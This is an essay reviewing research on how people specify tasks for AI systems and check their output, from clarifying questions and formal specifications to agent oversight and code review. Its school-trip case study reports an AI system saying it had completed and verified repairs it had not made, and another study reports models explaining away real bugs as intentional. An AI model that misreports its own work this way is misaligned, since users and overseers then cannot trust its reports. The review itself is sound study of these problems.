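Suppose the accountant needs one minute to answer a question and three minutes to deal with each invoice the system wrongly flags. These numbers and the others below are invented.

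| Question | Invoices affected | Chance of a wrong guess | Expected loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the list include invoices paid in instalments? | 40 | 25% | 0.25 × 40 × 3 = 30 minutes |
| Should it include invoices for exactly 10,000? | 0 | 10% | 0.10 × 0 × 3 = 0 minutes |

The first question removes an ambiguity and saves her about half an hour on average. The second wastes a minute, because she wrote "over 10,000", which already answers it, and no invoice in her records is for exactly that amount. An agent could find this out by reading the records before asking. The question about day 30 affects only invoice 1042 but is still worth asking, because a missed duplicate could cost her department 12,000.

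How long a question delays the work also depends on when the agent asks it. If an agent stops halfway through a long task while the user is at lunch, a question that takes a minute to answer can delay the work by an hour. The agent can reduce this delay by asking all its questions at the start, or by making an assumption, continuing and reporting what it assumed. Generated controls work similarly, since they come with an answer already filled in, and the user only has to change it if it is wrong.

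Users also need to understand the question. If the accountant didn't know what a key was, she couldn't answer "Should I match on the invoice key or on supplier and amount?", but she could answer "Are 77 and 77-A the same bill?" at a glance. A programmer might understand the first question but not know the answer to the second. Clarifying questions therefore work only when they draw on knowledge the user already has.

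A model must detect that a request is missing something before it can ask a useful question about it. Yang and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 that found models often have trouble detecting ambiguity in users' requests. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reviews earlier work in which models also responded to incomplete requests by hedging or refusing, neither of which supplies the missing details. The same paper describes a system that rewrote users' instructions to allow for missing details and got better answers. Rewriting takes none of the user's time, but the added details are guesses unless the user checks them.

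Direct evidence that questions improve results is harder to find in these studies. In *Beyond Prompts*, users answered human assistants' questions with details they did not give GPT-4. But they could speak to the human assistants and had to type to GPT-4, so they may have shared more partly because they were talking aloud. The study also relied on conversations and interviews, and reported no scores for the results. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, some people mentioned missing symptoms only after the model asked, but model users as a group did no better than the control group.

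Structured guidance has shown a clearer benefit in spreadsheets. One experimental assistant leads users through a plan based on how experts build spreadsheets and offers three next steps at each turn. In a study with 20 spreadsheet programmers, it improved the quality of their spreadsheets. The assistant also built each sheet piece by piece, which may explain some of the improvement.

### The case for free text

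People can use free text without learning anything new, and for many requests it takes less effort than any alternative. Eight of the 12 participants in Zhang and colleagues' study preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks, where sliders and menus only gave them more to think about. These participants were experienced prompters, but non-programmers can also do well with a plain sentence, as they did on Feldman and Anderson's ampersand problem.

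Underspecification also matters less when someone needs only one good answer. Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary users can keep trying until they get a response they like, while a developer's prompt has to work for requests nobody has seen yet. Someone who wants a retirement toast can read the draft and ask for more jokes. The accountant can't do this as easily, because a list that omits a duplicate looks much like a complete one.

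Free text also lets people ask for things that a form's designer did not anticipate. Five of the 12 participants edited the prompt directly when the controls did not offer what they wanted. The accountant might add, "ignore the refunds from the March system failure", which neither a designer nor a model would offer as a tick box. Replacing text with controls does not remove the limit on how many requirements a model can follow, because most menu choices become text in the prompt. A form with 19 fields may therefore overload a model just as a prompt with 19 requirements does.

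Most of the systems described here therefore keep a text box and add other kinds of input. A user types a request and, if the first result is not good enough, adjusts a slider, corrects a step or answers a question. The accountant, for example, could type her original sentence, answer the question about instalments and label invoices 77, 77-A and 1042.

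## Can people write and read tests and formal specifications well enough to rely on them?

When the accountant labels invoice 1042 as a duplicate, she has almost written a test. A formal specification would state the rule for every invoice. A computer can check a program against either, but she still has to decide whether the test or the rule matches what she wants. People judge single cases fairly well, but they often misread general rules, even after some training.

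### One test and one formula

Her request could become this test:

flag(payment records) must include invoice 1042

It could also become this formula, in which ⇔ means "exactly when":

For every invoice *i*: flagged(*i*) ⇔ amount(*i*) > 10,000, and *i* has two different payments *p* and *q*, each for the full amount, with |date(*p*) − date(*q*)| ≤ 30

A program that flags every invoice over 10,000 would pass the test, because its list would include invoice 1042. The formula rules that program out, because the program would also flag invoice 310, which her department paid in instalments. But the formula requires both payments to be for the same invoice number, so a program could satisfy it and still leave out 77 and 77-A, which she knows are one bill. A test that named invoice 77 would catch that error, but a proof that the program obeys the formula on all possible records would not, because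 the formula is wrong.

### Reading a formula

Temporal logics are formal languages for rules about time, and engineers use them to specify how robots and other systems must behave. A rule in signal temporal logic might require a quantity to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Researchers often say such rules are easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made such claims, and none had tested them on anyone but the papers' own authors.

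They then tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the use of mathematical logic to specify and check systems. Participants saw a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification for the blue team's moves, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans that lost. Each person judged 30 cases after instructions and practice questions, and earned more for each correct answer.

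On average, they got 45 per cent right. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

| What varied | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiarity with formal methods | More familiar people scored somewhat higher (correlation 0.28) |
| Presentation as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree | No significant difference |
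| Length and nesting of the specification (17 to 49 symbols) | No significant difference |
| Whether the specification was valid | People were mostly right about valid ones and mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss |

Participants preferred the English text, but it did not make them reliably more accurate, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the only problem. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and did not search for a losing one. The accountant would be doing the same if she saw that her formula flags 1042 and did not check what it misses.

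People familiar with formal methods were also very confident, and about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. However, everyone was new to this game, and experts normally have a machine check a system against a formula and seldom check the formula by hand. The 45 per cent is therefore not an error rate for engineers reviewing a system they know well.

Programmers seem to have similar trouble with simpler specifications, such as assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true, such as that a list contains no repeats. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested how accurately people could tell which machine-written assertions about a function were correct, given a description of what the function should do. It found that they judged the assertions poorly and were overconfident in their judgments.

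### Writing a formula

Linear temporal logic describes a sequence of moments with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began studying it after a roboticist made a mistake explaining it at a talk and neither the roboticist nor the audience noticed. For *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), they surveyed students on an applied logic course and researchers who already knew the logic. Participants made more errors when writing formulas than when explaining them.

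| Share of answers that were wrong | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Writing a formula from an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Many of the errors came from ideas that are reasonable in everyday English:

- Leaving out "always" was the most common writing error. For "a refunded invoice is never on the list", someone might write "refunded implies not listed". Without "always" in front, that formula applies only to the first moment.
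- About half of the 2021 students misread "until". In this logic, "listed until reviewed" guarantees that someone eventually reviews the invoice, but they read it as allowing the invoice to stay on the list forever.
- Students and researchers both misused "eventually". To say that a red light is on at exactly one moment, some wrote that eventually the light is on and is always off afterwards. A light that turns on and off five times before staying off also satisfies that formula.

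Participants could not try out their formulas in software. Doing so might have exposed some of these errors, but Greenman and colleagues point out that it would not expose them all, because a program and its formula can be wrong in the same way.

AI tools can help people write formal specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students used an AI tool to work in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. They had been learning Dafny for six weeks and succeeded on 85.7 per cent of their tasks. But the exercises came with tests that passed only if the specification was correct, so the students did not have to judge correctness themselves.

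### Asking about one case at a time

A system can spare people the formula by asking them about particular cases. TiCoder, which *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, does this for short programs:

1. The user describes the program in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests.
3. The system runs every test on every candidate.
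4. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
5. The user approves the test, rejects it or marks it as undefined, which means that the program need not handle that input.
6. The system discards the candidates that contradict the answer, then picks another test.
7. After a set number of questions, it returns the approved tests and the remaining programs.

It scores each test by how many candidates pass and fail:

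score = smaller group ÷ larger group

Suppose the model has written eight programs, one for each reading of the accountant's request. Four would put invoice 310 on the list and four would not, so a test about invoice 310 scores 4 ÷ 4 = 1. Either answer from her rules out four of the programs. A test about an invoice that all eight would list scores 0 ÷ 8 = 0.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the method with 15 people. Lahiri later described them all as professional developers, but the study lists nine as academics. Each person did three tasks. In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five, or say that none was correct. They used a different assistant each time: one showed only the programs, one first asked them to approve or reject two tests, and one asked them to supply the correct output for the same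 two tests.

| | Programs only | Approve or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental workload, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The increase from 40 to 84 per cent and both reductions in workload are statistically significant, but the increase to 64 per cent and the differences in time are not. The set-up favoured the tests. The researchers had chosen tests that removed at least one wrong program, so people who answered them correctly had only three or four programs left to examine. The interviewer also explained the task whenever someone was unsure what the program should do.

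People found it easier to recognise a right answer than to produce one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown that answer approved it, but half of those who had to fill it in wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved 3 if the tool had proposed it. Either mistake makes the system discard every correct program.

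They also tested the method on standard sets of programming problems, with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one set, the first program GPT-4 returned was right 67 per cent of the time without questions, 82 per cent after one approve-or-reject question and 84 per cent after five. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are upper limits for GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced.

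TiCoder asks only about cases on which its candidates disagree. If all eight programs matched payments by invoice number, a test about 77 and 77-A would score zero, and the accountant would probably never see it. She could easily say whether 310 belongs on the list, but everyone in the study could program, so the study provides no direct evidence about people like her. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) extends the idea to temporal logic. A person labels sequences of events and answers questions in ordinary language, and the system works out the formula. The researchers have not yet tested it with human users or with answers that are sometimes wrong.

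### Rules about what the user can see

Other researchers have made formal languages simple enough for people who don't program. A trigger-action rule has the form "if this happens, do that", such as "if someone opens the front door, turn on the hall light". Ur and colleagues studied such rules for smart homes in 2014. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in this line of research as evidence that non-programmers can understand these rules.

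Vir and colleagues use a similar structure to check web applications made by vibe coding. In their example, someone asks an agent to add a promotional code to a shop. The customer types the code and clicks "Apply", and the page announces "Discount applied!". The program has calculated the lower total but neither displays nor saves it, so the customer still pays full price. In FlowCheck, the user can require the click to change the total:

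P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A(x) | The user acts on x, for example by clicking it |
| w(x) | The program changes x |
| w(x, r(y)) | The program changes x using the value of y |
| call(x) | The program contacts an outside service |
| persist(x) | The program saves x so that it survives reloading the page |
| P(event \| action) = 1 | The event must follow the action every time |
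| P(event \| action) = 0 | The event must never follow the action |

Constraints can also contain conditions, arithmetic and words such as "and", "or" and "not". Users can build a constraint without typing, by clicking on parts of their running application to complete the sentence "When I take [action], these update: [component]". FlowCheck then searches the code, without running it, for every route the program could take after that action. The constraint fails in the broken shop because some routes end without changing the total.

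Even this short constraint is easy to get wrong. As written, it requires a new total after every click, including when the customer enters an invalid code, so a repaired shop that correctly ignored invalid codes would also fail. The user could add a condition that the code is valid, but would have to notice the problem first.

To find out which failures matter, Vir and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the commercial tool Lovable each build four applications and then change them in three stages. They found 23 distinct failures. For instance, all three systems recorded favourite pictures by their position, so the wrong pictures could be marked as favourites after the page reloaded. The language can fully express and check 11 of the 23. Some of the rest depend on what happens while the program runs, such as whether swiping a card brings up the next product.

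For the main test, the researchers built four more applications, wrote 14 to 21 constraints for each and had an agent introduce 30 faults that violated them. FlowCheck caught all 30 with no false alarms. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Pro to find bugs in the same code, using three prompts of increasing detail. Claude did best, finding 26 of the 30 faults with the most detailed prompt. The models often missed faults that appeared on only one path through the code or involved two separate actions. Sometimes they found a fault but explained it away as intentional.

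The comparison favoured FlowCheck, which had constraints that described exactly what the faults broke, while the models had at most a list of features and a checklist of things to examine. The researchers also ran each model only once with each prompt. The result is better evidence for the value of stating what a program must do than for FlowCheck's ability to find unknown bugs. Models also caught more faults in one application when they wrote constraints themselves. Out of seven faults, Claude caught six instead of five, DeepSeek five instead of three, and Gemini four instead of three. However, only 34 to 44 per cent of Claude's constraints were valid. The rest were invalid mostly because of errors in names and syntax.

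Vir and colleagues tested no end users, so it is unknown whether people without programming expertise can write these constraints correctly. They plan to study how vibe coders use the language and interpret its results. FlowCheck also cannot fully check applications built with popular frameworks such as React, and it generally checks where a value comes from but not the arithmetic that produced it. The accountant could require the "Check payments" button to update her list from the payment records, but that would not settle whether instalments count as duplicates.

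### If an AI system writes the specification

Writing formulas is the harder task for people, and AI systems have become good at it. Unlike the prose documents of spec-driven development, formulas also let a machine check the code against them. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), a system called LeetProof wrote specifications for 188 benchmark problems, and the researchers compared these with existing reference specifications. They classed 169 as correct or defensible and five as genuine errors, and concluded that LeetProof captured the intent 97.4 per cent of the time. If the accountant could expect that success rate, she might reasonably skip reading the formula.

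Benchmark problems, however, come with descriptions meant to be complete enough to work from. The accountant's sentence has eight readings, and a model could translate one perfectly but still have chosen the wrong one. A proof won't reveal that mistake, just as a machine-checked proof in mathematics guarantees only the theorem as written.

*AuXSpec* (2026) shows that a proof can succeed even when the specification is wrong, if both come from the same process. Researchers checked 300 problems, each with a logical condition on the result and an executable version of that condition. They tried to prove that the two versions agreed, and people separately compared each specification with the problem's description. Together, the two methods found 14 specification errors, of which human review found 12 and the proof attempts found five. In nine cases, the researchers had already completed a proof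 before a reviewer noticed that the condition was wrong, because both versions contained the same error. The reviewers had a set question for each part of a specification, which may have helped them. There may also be errors that neither method found.

Software can check a specification by comparing independent attempts at it instead of asking a person. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) has a model write the specification separately in two specially designed languages, and accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Choosing the most common of many attempts is less safe. In one example, eight of 30 attempts made the same mistake and only five were right. Comparing two languages should catch more translation errors, but it cannot recover a fact missing from the request. If both versions match the accountant's payments by invoice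 number, the solver will find them equivalent even if that is the wrong way to match them.

Someone who knows the program's purpose therefore needs to check the specification, and asking whether it seems clear is not enough. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones, both for clarity and for capturing what the program was meant to do. But the students did not have to find errors, and people in Siu and colleagues' experiment were often confident when they were wrong, so high ratings are weak evidence that readers would notice a mistake.

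Even experts can miss a one-symbol error in a specification. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required every element in the result to be in both lists, but not every shared element to be in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Automated checks found this gap. Across the whole set of specifications, they found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that human labelling had missed.

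Those checks use cases with known answers. A specification is sound on a case if it accepts the right answer. Its completeness is the share of deliberately altered answers it rejects. For the accountant's invoices 77, 77-A, 310 and 1042, the right answer lists all except 310. The altered answers below are an empty list, the right list without 1042, and the right list with 310 added.

| Specification | Accepts the right list? | Altered lists rejected |
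|---|---|---|
| The original formula, which matches by invoice number | No | 3 of 3 |
| Corrected to match by supplier and amount, but with "only if" instead of "exactly when" | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Corrected to match by supplier and amount, with "exactly when" | Yes | 3 of 3 |

The first formula fails because it rejects the list she knows is right. The second accepts that list, but it also accepts the empty list and the list without 1042. She can expose both faults without reading any logic by labelling four invoices and having a machine check the formulas against her labels.

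The most promising division of work in these studies has an AI system write the formula and the person who knows the subject judge cases that would expose its mistakes. This still depends on somebody choosing the right cases. If the accountant's four invoices had not included 77 and 77-A, the original formula would have passed every check in the table.

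## How do users check results, and how does that depend on what they know?

The accountant can check her list of flagged invoices without a formula by looking it over, comparing it with duplicates she already knows about, or asking a colleague. Each method relies on a different oracle, or way of telling whether a result is correct, so each requires different knowledge and misses different errors.

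### Six ways to check

| Method | What the user needs | What it could miss in the payment list |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program | Enough understanding to recognise a failure on the screen | A list that appears normally but leaves out 77 and 77-A |
| Compare the output with known facts | Some right answers from elsewhere, such as duplicates that suppliers have already refunded | Mistakes on invoices whose status nobody knows |
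| Read the code or the explanation | Programming expertise for the code, domain expertise for the explanation | Oddities in the data, such as one supplier entered under two names |
| Test chosen cases | Domain expertise to pick awkward cases and supply the right answers | Any case that nobody thought to include |
| Ask the AI system to check itself | Almost nothing | A misunderstanding that the system repeats when it checks |
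| Ask another person | A colleague with the missing knowledge and enough time | Whatever the colleague does not know or skims over |

Running the program is the easiest check for most people because anyone can see a crash or an empty screen, but it is a weak check. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 academic and practitioner sources, warns that people often accept code because of how it behaves, without reading all of it, so mistakes can pass unnoticed.

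Using two checks helps most when they fail in different ways. Suppose each check catches 70 of every 100 errors. If their failures are unrelated, the second check catches 70 per cent of the 30 errors the first one missed, leaving 9. If both checks miss the same errors, all 30 remain. The accountant would therefore learn more from a bank statement than from asking the AI system to check its own list.

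### What vibe coders say they do

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who vibe code: 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professional developers. The three groups had similar views of the risks. They tended to agree that AI-generated code is useful for prototypes but often flawed, and that it can look correct but behave incorrectly.

About 45 per cent of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, while about the same share of novices said they often do so. Only non-developers answered "never". Participants also rated how well several habits described them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

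| Median agreement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I run the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I test or review it carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I run it once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I reprompt instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

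Only the last two rows show statistically significant differences, and both concern what people do after something has gone wrong. People who can't read code can still run it and notice a fault, but then they can do little except describe the fault to the AI system and hope that it finds the cause. Fawzy and colleagues point out that people may also reprompt because it is efficient.

Programming practice seems to explain part of the difference in checking. When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for people's habits, those who spent more hours a week coding without AI checked more often. Each step up the scale of hours raised the odds of more frequent checking by about 15 per cent. Neither the hours people spent vibe coding nor how long they had been doing it predicted how often they checked. Being a non-developer, novice or professional no longer made a significant difference, but the estimates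 were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

These are all self-reports, so they show only what people believe they do, and "checking" may mean clicking a few buttons to one person and reading every line to another. Professionals may also check more because mistakes have worse consequences for them. Of the professionals, 69 per cent vibe coded for work, compared with 28 per cent of non-developers. The division into groups was also somewhat unreliable, because 25 of the 96 people whose answers the researchers could compare described their experience differently four weeks later. Unlike a survey, experiments with deliberately wrong advice can show which errors people catch.

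### How analysts check an analysis

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professional analysts decide whether an AI system had answered questions about data correctly. Thirteen were at most somewhat comfortable with programming. The researchers used real output from OpenAI's Code Interpreter and showed each answer with its code, a plain-English explanation, and the data before and after each main step.

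Eight of the ten main tasks contained an error. Three of them show why reading the procedure is not always enough:

- Asked how many items bought in November customers had returned, the system counted units instead of distinct products. An analyst could find this in the explanation, but only by knowing which count the company wanted.
- Asked for the top-rated Nivea products, it left out those listed under "Nivea Men". Code that selects the brand "Nivea" looks right until someone looks at the brand names in the data.
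- Asked which hotels had fallen in a ranking since 2021, it misread a column headed "2021" as the old ranks. The column was only a marker, as a glance at its values would suggest.

The analysts usually began with the procedure, trying to work out what the AI system had done. Once they noticed a possible problem, they checked whether the data made sense. They also combined the two, for example by looking at a table to understand a step in the explanation. Starting with the procedure is reasonable, but an analyst who finds nothing odd in a fluent explanation may never look at the brand names. The accountant might likewise approve a rule that matches payments by invoice number, and think of 77 and 77-A only when she saw them side by side in the records.

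Gu and colleagues' participants had more reason to be careful than most users. A practice task had shown them that the system made mistakes, and their only job was to judge its work. They also could not ask the system follow-up questions. The study therefore describes how analysts check when they intend to, but not how often they check in ordinary work.

### A teacher tests an application

A non-programmer can do much more to check software than run it once, but this takes time. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how a primary-school teacher with no background in software development made an application for managing school trips. She wrote most of a detailed description in Romanian, with rules such as a class size of 10 to 27 pupils. Google AI Studio, a tool that builds applications from prompts, produced the first version in about seven minutes.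 Testing that version took more than 24 hours.

Their second paper, Mancas and Mancas (2026), in *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging*, follows the repairs. The method needs patience more than programming expertise:

1. Test every requirement in the original description, and every feature that the AI system added without being asked.
2. Send the system a list of everything that is wrong or missing.
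3. Test each of those points in the new version, along with any new features.
4. Repeat until they all pass, then test the whole application again in case a repair has broken something else.

The third step mattered because the system's reports were unreliable. After each round of repairs, it replied that it had completed and verified the changes, but the testers twice found that it had not.

| What the system reported | What the testers found |
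|---|---|
| All reports include subtotals | The reports had grand totals but no subtotals |
| Users can save a backup in the format of Microsoft Access | Access could not open the file |
| Users can copy selected cells from reports | This worked in forms and queries, but not in reports |

The work took four rounds, with more than 56 hours of human time and about three hours and 20 minutes of AI time. In the last round, the testers found no remaining faults and shared the application with the teacher's colleagues. Mancas and Mancas say this proves that even non-developers can obtain a "bug-free" application, but it could still have faults that the two testers didn't think to test for.

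The teacher also had help from her co-author, a computer scientist, who designed the testing method, added technical requirements to her description and did about a fifth of the testing and repair work. He was responsible for the structure of the database and its backups, where one of the most dangerous faults appeared. The system had set up the exported database so that deleting a county would also delete its towns, schools, classes and trips. A user could discover this by deleting a county, but few would think to try, and the application would seem to work normally until someone did.

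This is a single application, and only the people who made it tested it. The teacher was also an unusual beginner, since she was skilled at using Access applications and had completed a course on Google's AI tools. Still, the case shows how domain expertise can help. Someone who organises school trips can tell that a list of unpaid fees needs dates of birth, because two pupils may have the same name.

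### When the result looks finished

Few people will spend 56 hours checking a result, and a polished result may not seem to need checking. Anthropic (2026) examined this in its AI Fluency Index, using 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. A model recorded whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use, such as giving examples or checking facts. Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an application, in 12.3 per cent of the conversations.

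| Behaviour by the user | Difference when Claude made an artifact, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

People gave more direction but showed fewer signs of evaluating the answer. Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Users may assume that work that looks finished is finished. They may care less about factual precision in these tasks, such as when they are designing a screen rather than writing a legal analysis. Or they may check the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

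The drop in questioning is a concern if a neat layout discourages people from looking for errors, but not if they run the code elsewhere. The 20-professional study shows how misleading a neat result can be, since some notebooks looked complete but contained a circular error. The index cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it records only what people type.

Users questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often in conversations where they refined the work as in those where they did not. Harder tasks or more careful users may explain both behaviours, and longer conversations leave more room for any behaviour to appear, so the difference does not show that refining makes people more critical.

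The index also does not measure expertise, so the results can't show whether domain experts, programmers or experienced AI users question finished work more than others do. And an accountant who reads a list, finds no errors and says nothing looks the same in the data as someone who never reads it.

### Supervising an agent

Users can also check an agent's work and step in while it is still working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how automatic approval and interruptions in Claude Code varied with users' experience of the tool. When Anthropic collected the data in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code normally asked for permission before each action, but users could have it approve actions automatically. They could also interrupt it at any time. A turn is the work an agent does between a user's instruction and the point where it stops.

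| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic sees a change in strategy as users gain experience. Newer users approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. In Anthropic's view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and does not require approving every action.

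The Decoder, a technology news site, takes a less favourable view, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often. They still leave about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted, and many interruptions are not made to catch mistakes. Across all users, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares are the same at every level of experience, interruptions that add context or correct the agent rise with experience from about 1.6 to 2.9 per 100 turns. Whether that is enough depends on how many turns needed correcting, which Anthropic did not measure.

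Other factors could also produce the pattern. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed newcomers towards approving each action. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have supervised agents differently from the start. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the report's publication in February had averaged about five a day.

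People may lose little by giving up manual approval if they were barely reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of them. Anthropic suggests that manual review can become a habit, but also that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The value of manual approval depends on the other 3 per cent, since refusing one harmful command could justify many routine approvals. Anthropic has now made automatic operation the default on several plans, so the earlier figures describe users who had to choose it.

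The evidence therefore shows a different kind of oversight, but not clearly a better or worse one. Researchers could test which is better by planting faulty actions in agents' work and counting how many each group of users stops before the actions do damage. The answer may also differ outside software. Anthropic notes that code is unusually easy to test and review before release, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. To interrupt an agent at the right moment, an accountant needs to recognise a bad accounting decision as it happens, and practice with Claude Code alone would not teach her to do that.

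### When there is more to check than people can review

Even experts have limited time to check results. In many software teams, a developer submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company, using data from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

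| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its goal after ten months, but by He and colleagues' main estimate, each developer's own use of AI accounted for an increase of only about 46 per cent. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

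People also left written comments on a smaller share of the pull requests they reviewed, down from about 44 to 31 per cent. This does not prove that they reviewed less carefully, since a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say. But the typical reviewer wrote about as many commented reviews each month as before and approved about twice as many changes without comment, as one would expect if reviewers had no more time for careful review.

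The quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss faults nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound rather than typical of the industry.

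Other data suggest that reviewers are under pressure at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for both AI-written and other changes. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61 per cent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular public projects had no recorded review, although people may have looked at some of them without recording it. Agents wrote 72 per cent of the recorded review comments.

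## Does expertise protect people from accepting wrong output?

People who check an answer by reading it catch only the errors they recognise. Researchers measure how often people do so by deliberately giving them wrong advice and counting how many accept it. Experienced people usually resist wrong advice better than beginners, but in some experiments even specialists get about half of these cases wrong. Experts also reject much correct advice, which can do more harm than accepting wrong advice.

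### A chatbot that gives the tempting answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested general reasoning, which needs no specialist knowledge. Participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

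In the first of their three experiments, held in a laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. Those with access opened the chat on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of the right answers and 79.8 per cent of the wrong ones.

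The second figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have reached the tempting answer by themselves. People who worked alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points. But people opened the chat on only 52.8 per cent of the questions with wrong advice. If the chatbot made no difference to the other questions, accuracy fell by about 27 points on those where people used it (14.3 / 0.528). By that estimate, in about a third of the cases in which people followed wrong advice, they would have been right without the chatbot (27 / 79.8), and in the rest they would have been wrong anyway.

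Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, and those who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed it less often.

People can become more selective about which advice they follow. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The experiment combined money with feedback, so either could explain the improvement. Immediate feedback is rare in ordinary work, where the accountant may learn about a missed duplicate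 only when a supplier mentions it, if at all.

### Questions that few people can answer

Sometimes the best response is "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could give that response to six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. In some groups, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

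| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: people could ask the model | 36% | 6% |
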